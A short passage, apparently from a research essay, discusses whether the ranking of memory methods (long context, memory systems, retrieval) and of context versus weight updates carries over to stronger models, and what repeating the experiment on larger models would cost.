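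The ranking of methods may carry over to stronger models better than the size of their effects. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to repeat part of the comparison of long contexts, memory systems and retrieval in *MemoryArena*. Scores rose slightly and the relative results stayed the same. But all of those methods work through the context, so this doesn't show that a ranking of context updates against weight updates would hold.

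A frontier laboratory could run the November experiment on its own best model, and may already have done so. Outside researchers could try it on a large open model. Devine and colleagues have already generated adapters for one, so model size alone no longer rules this out. Most of the computation would go into the attempts, since GRPO needed 32 for each task, and into repeating the whole series in enough different orders to distinguish a two-point gain from chance.
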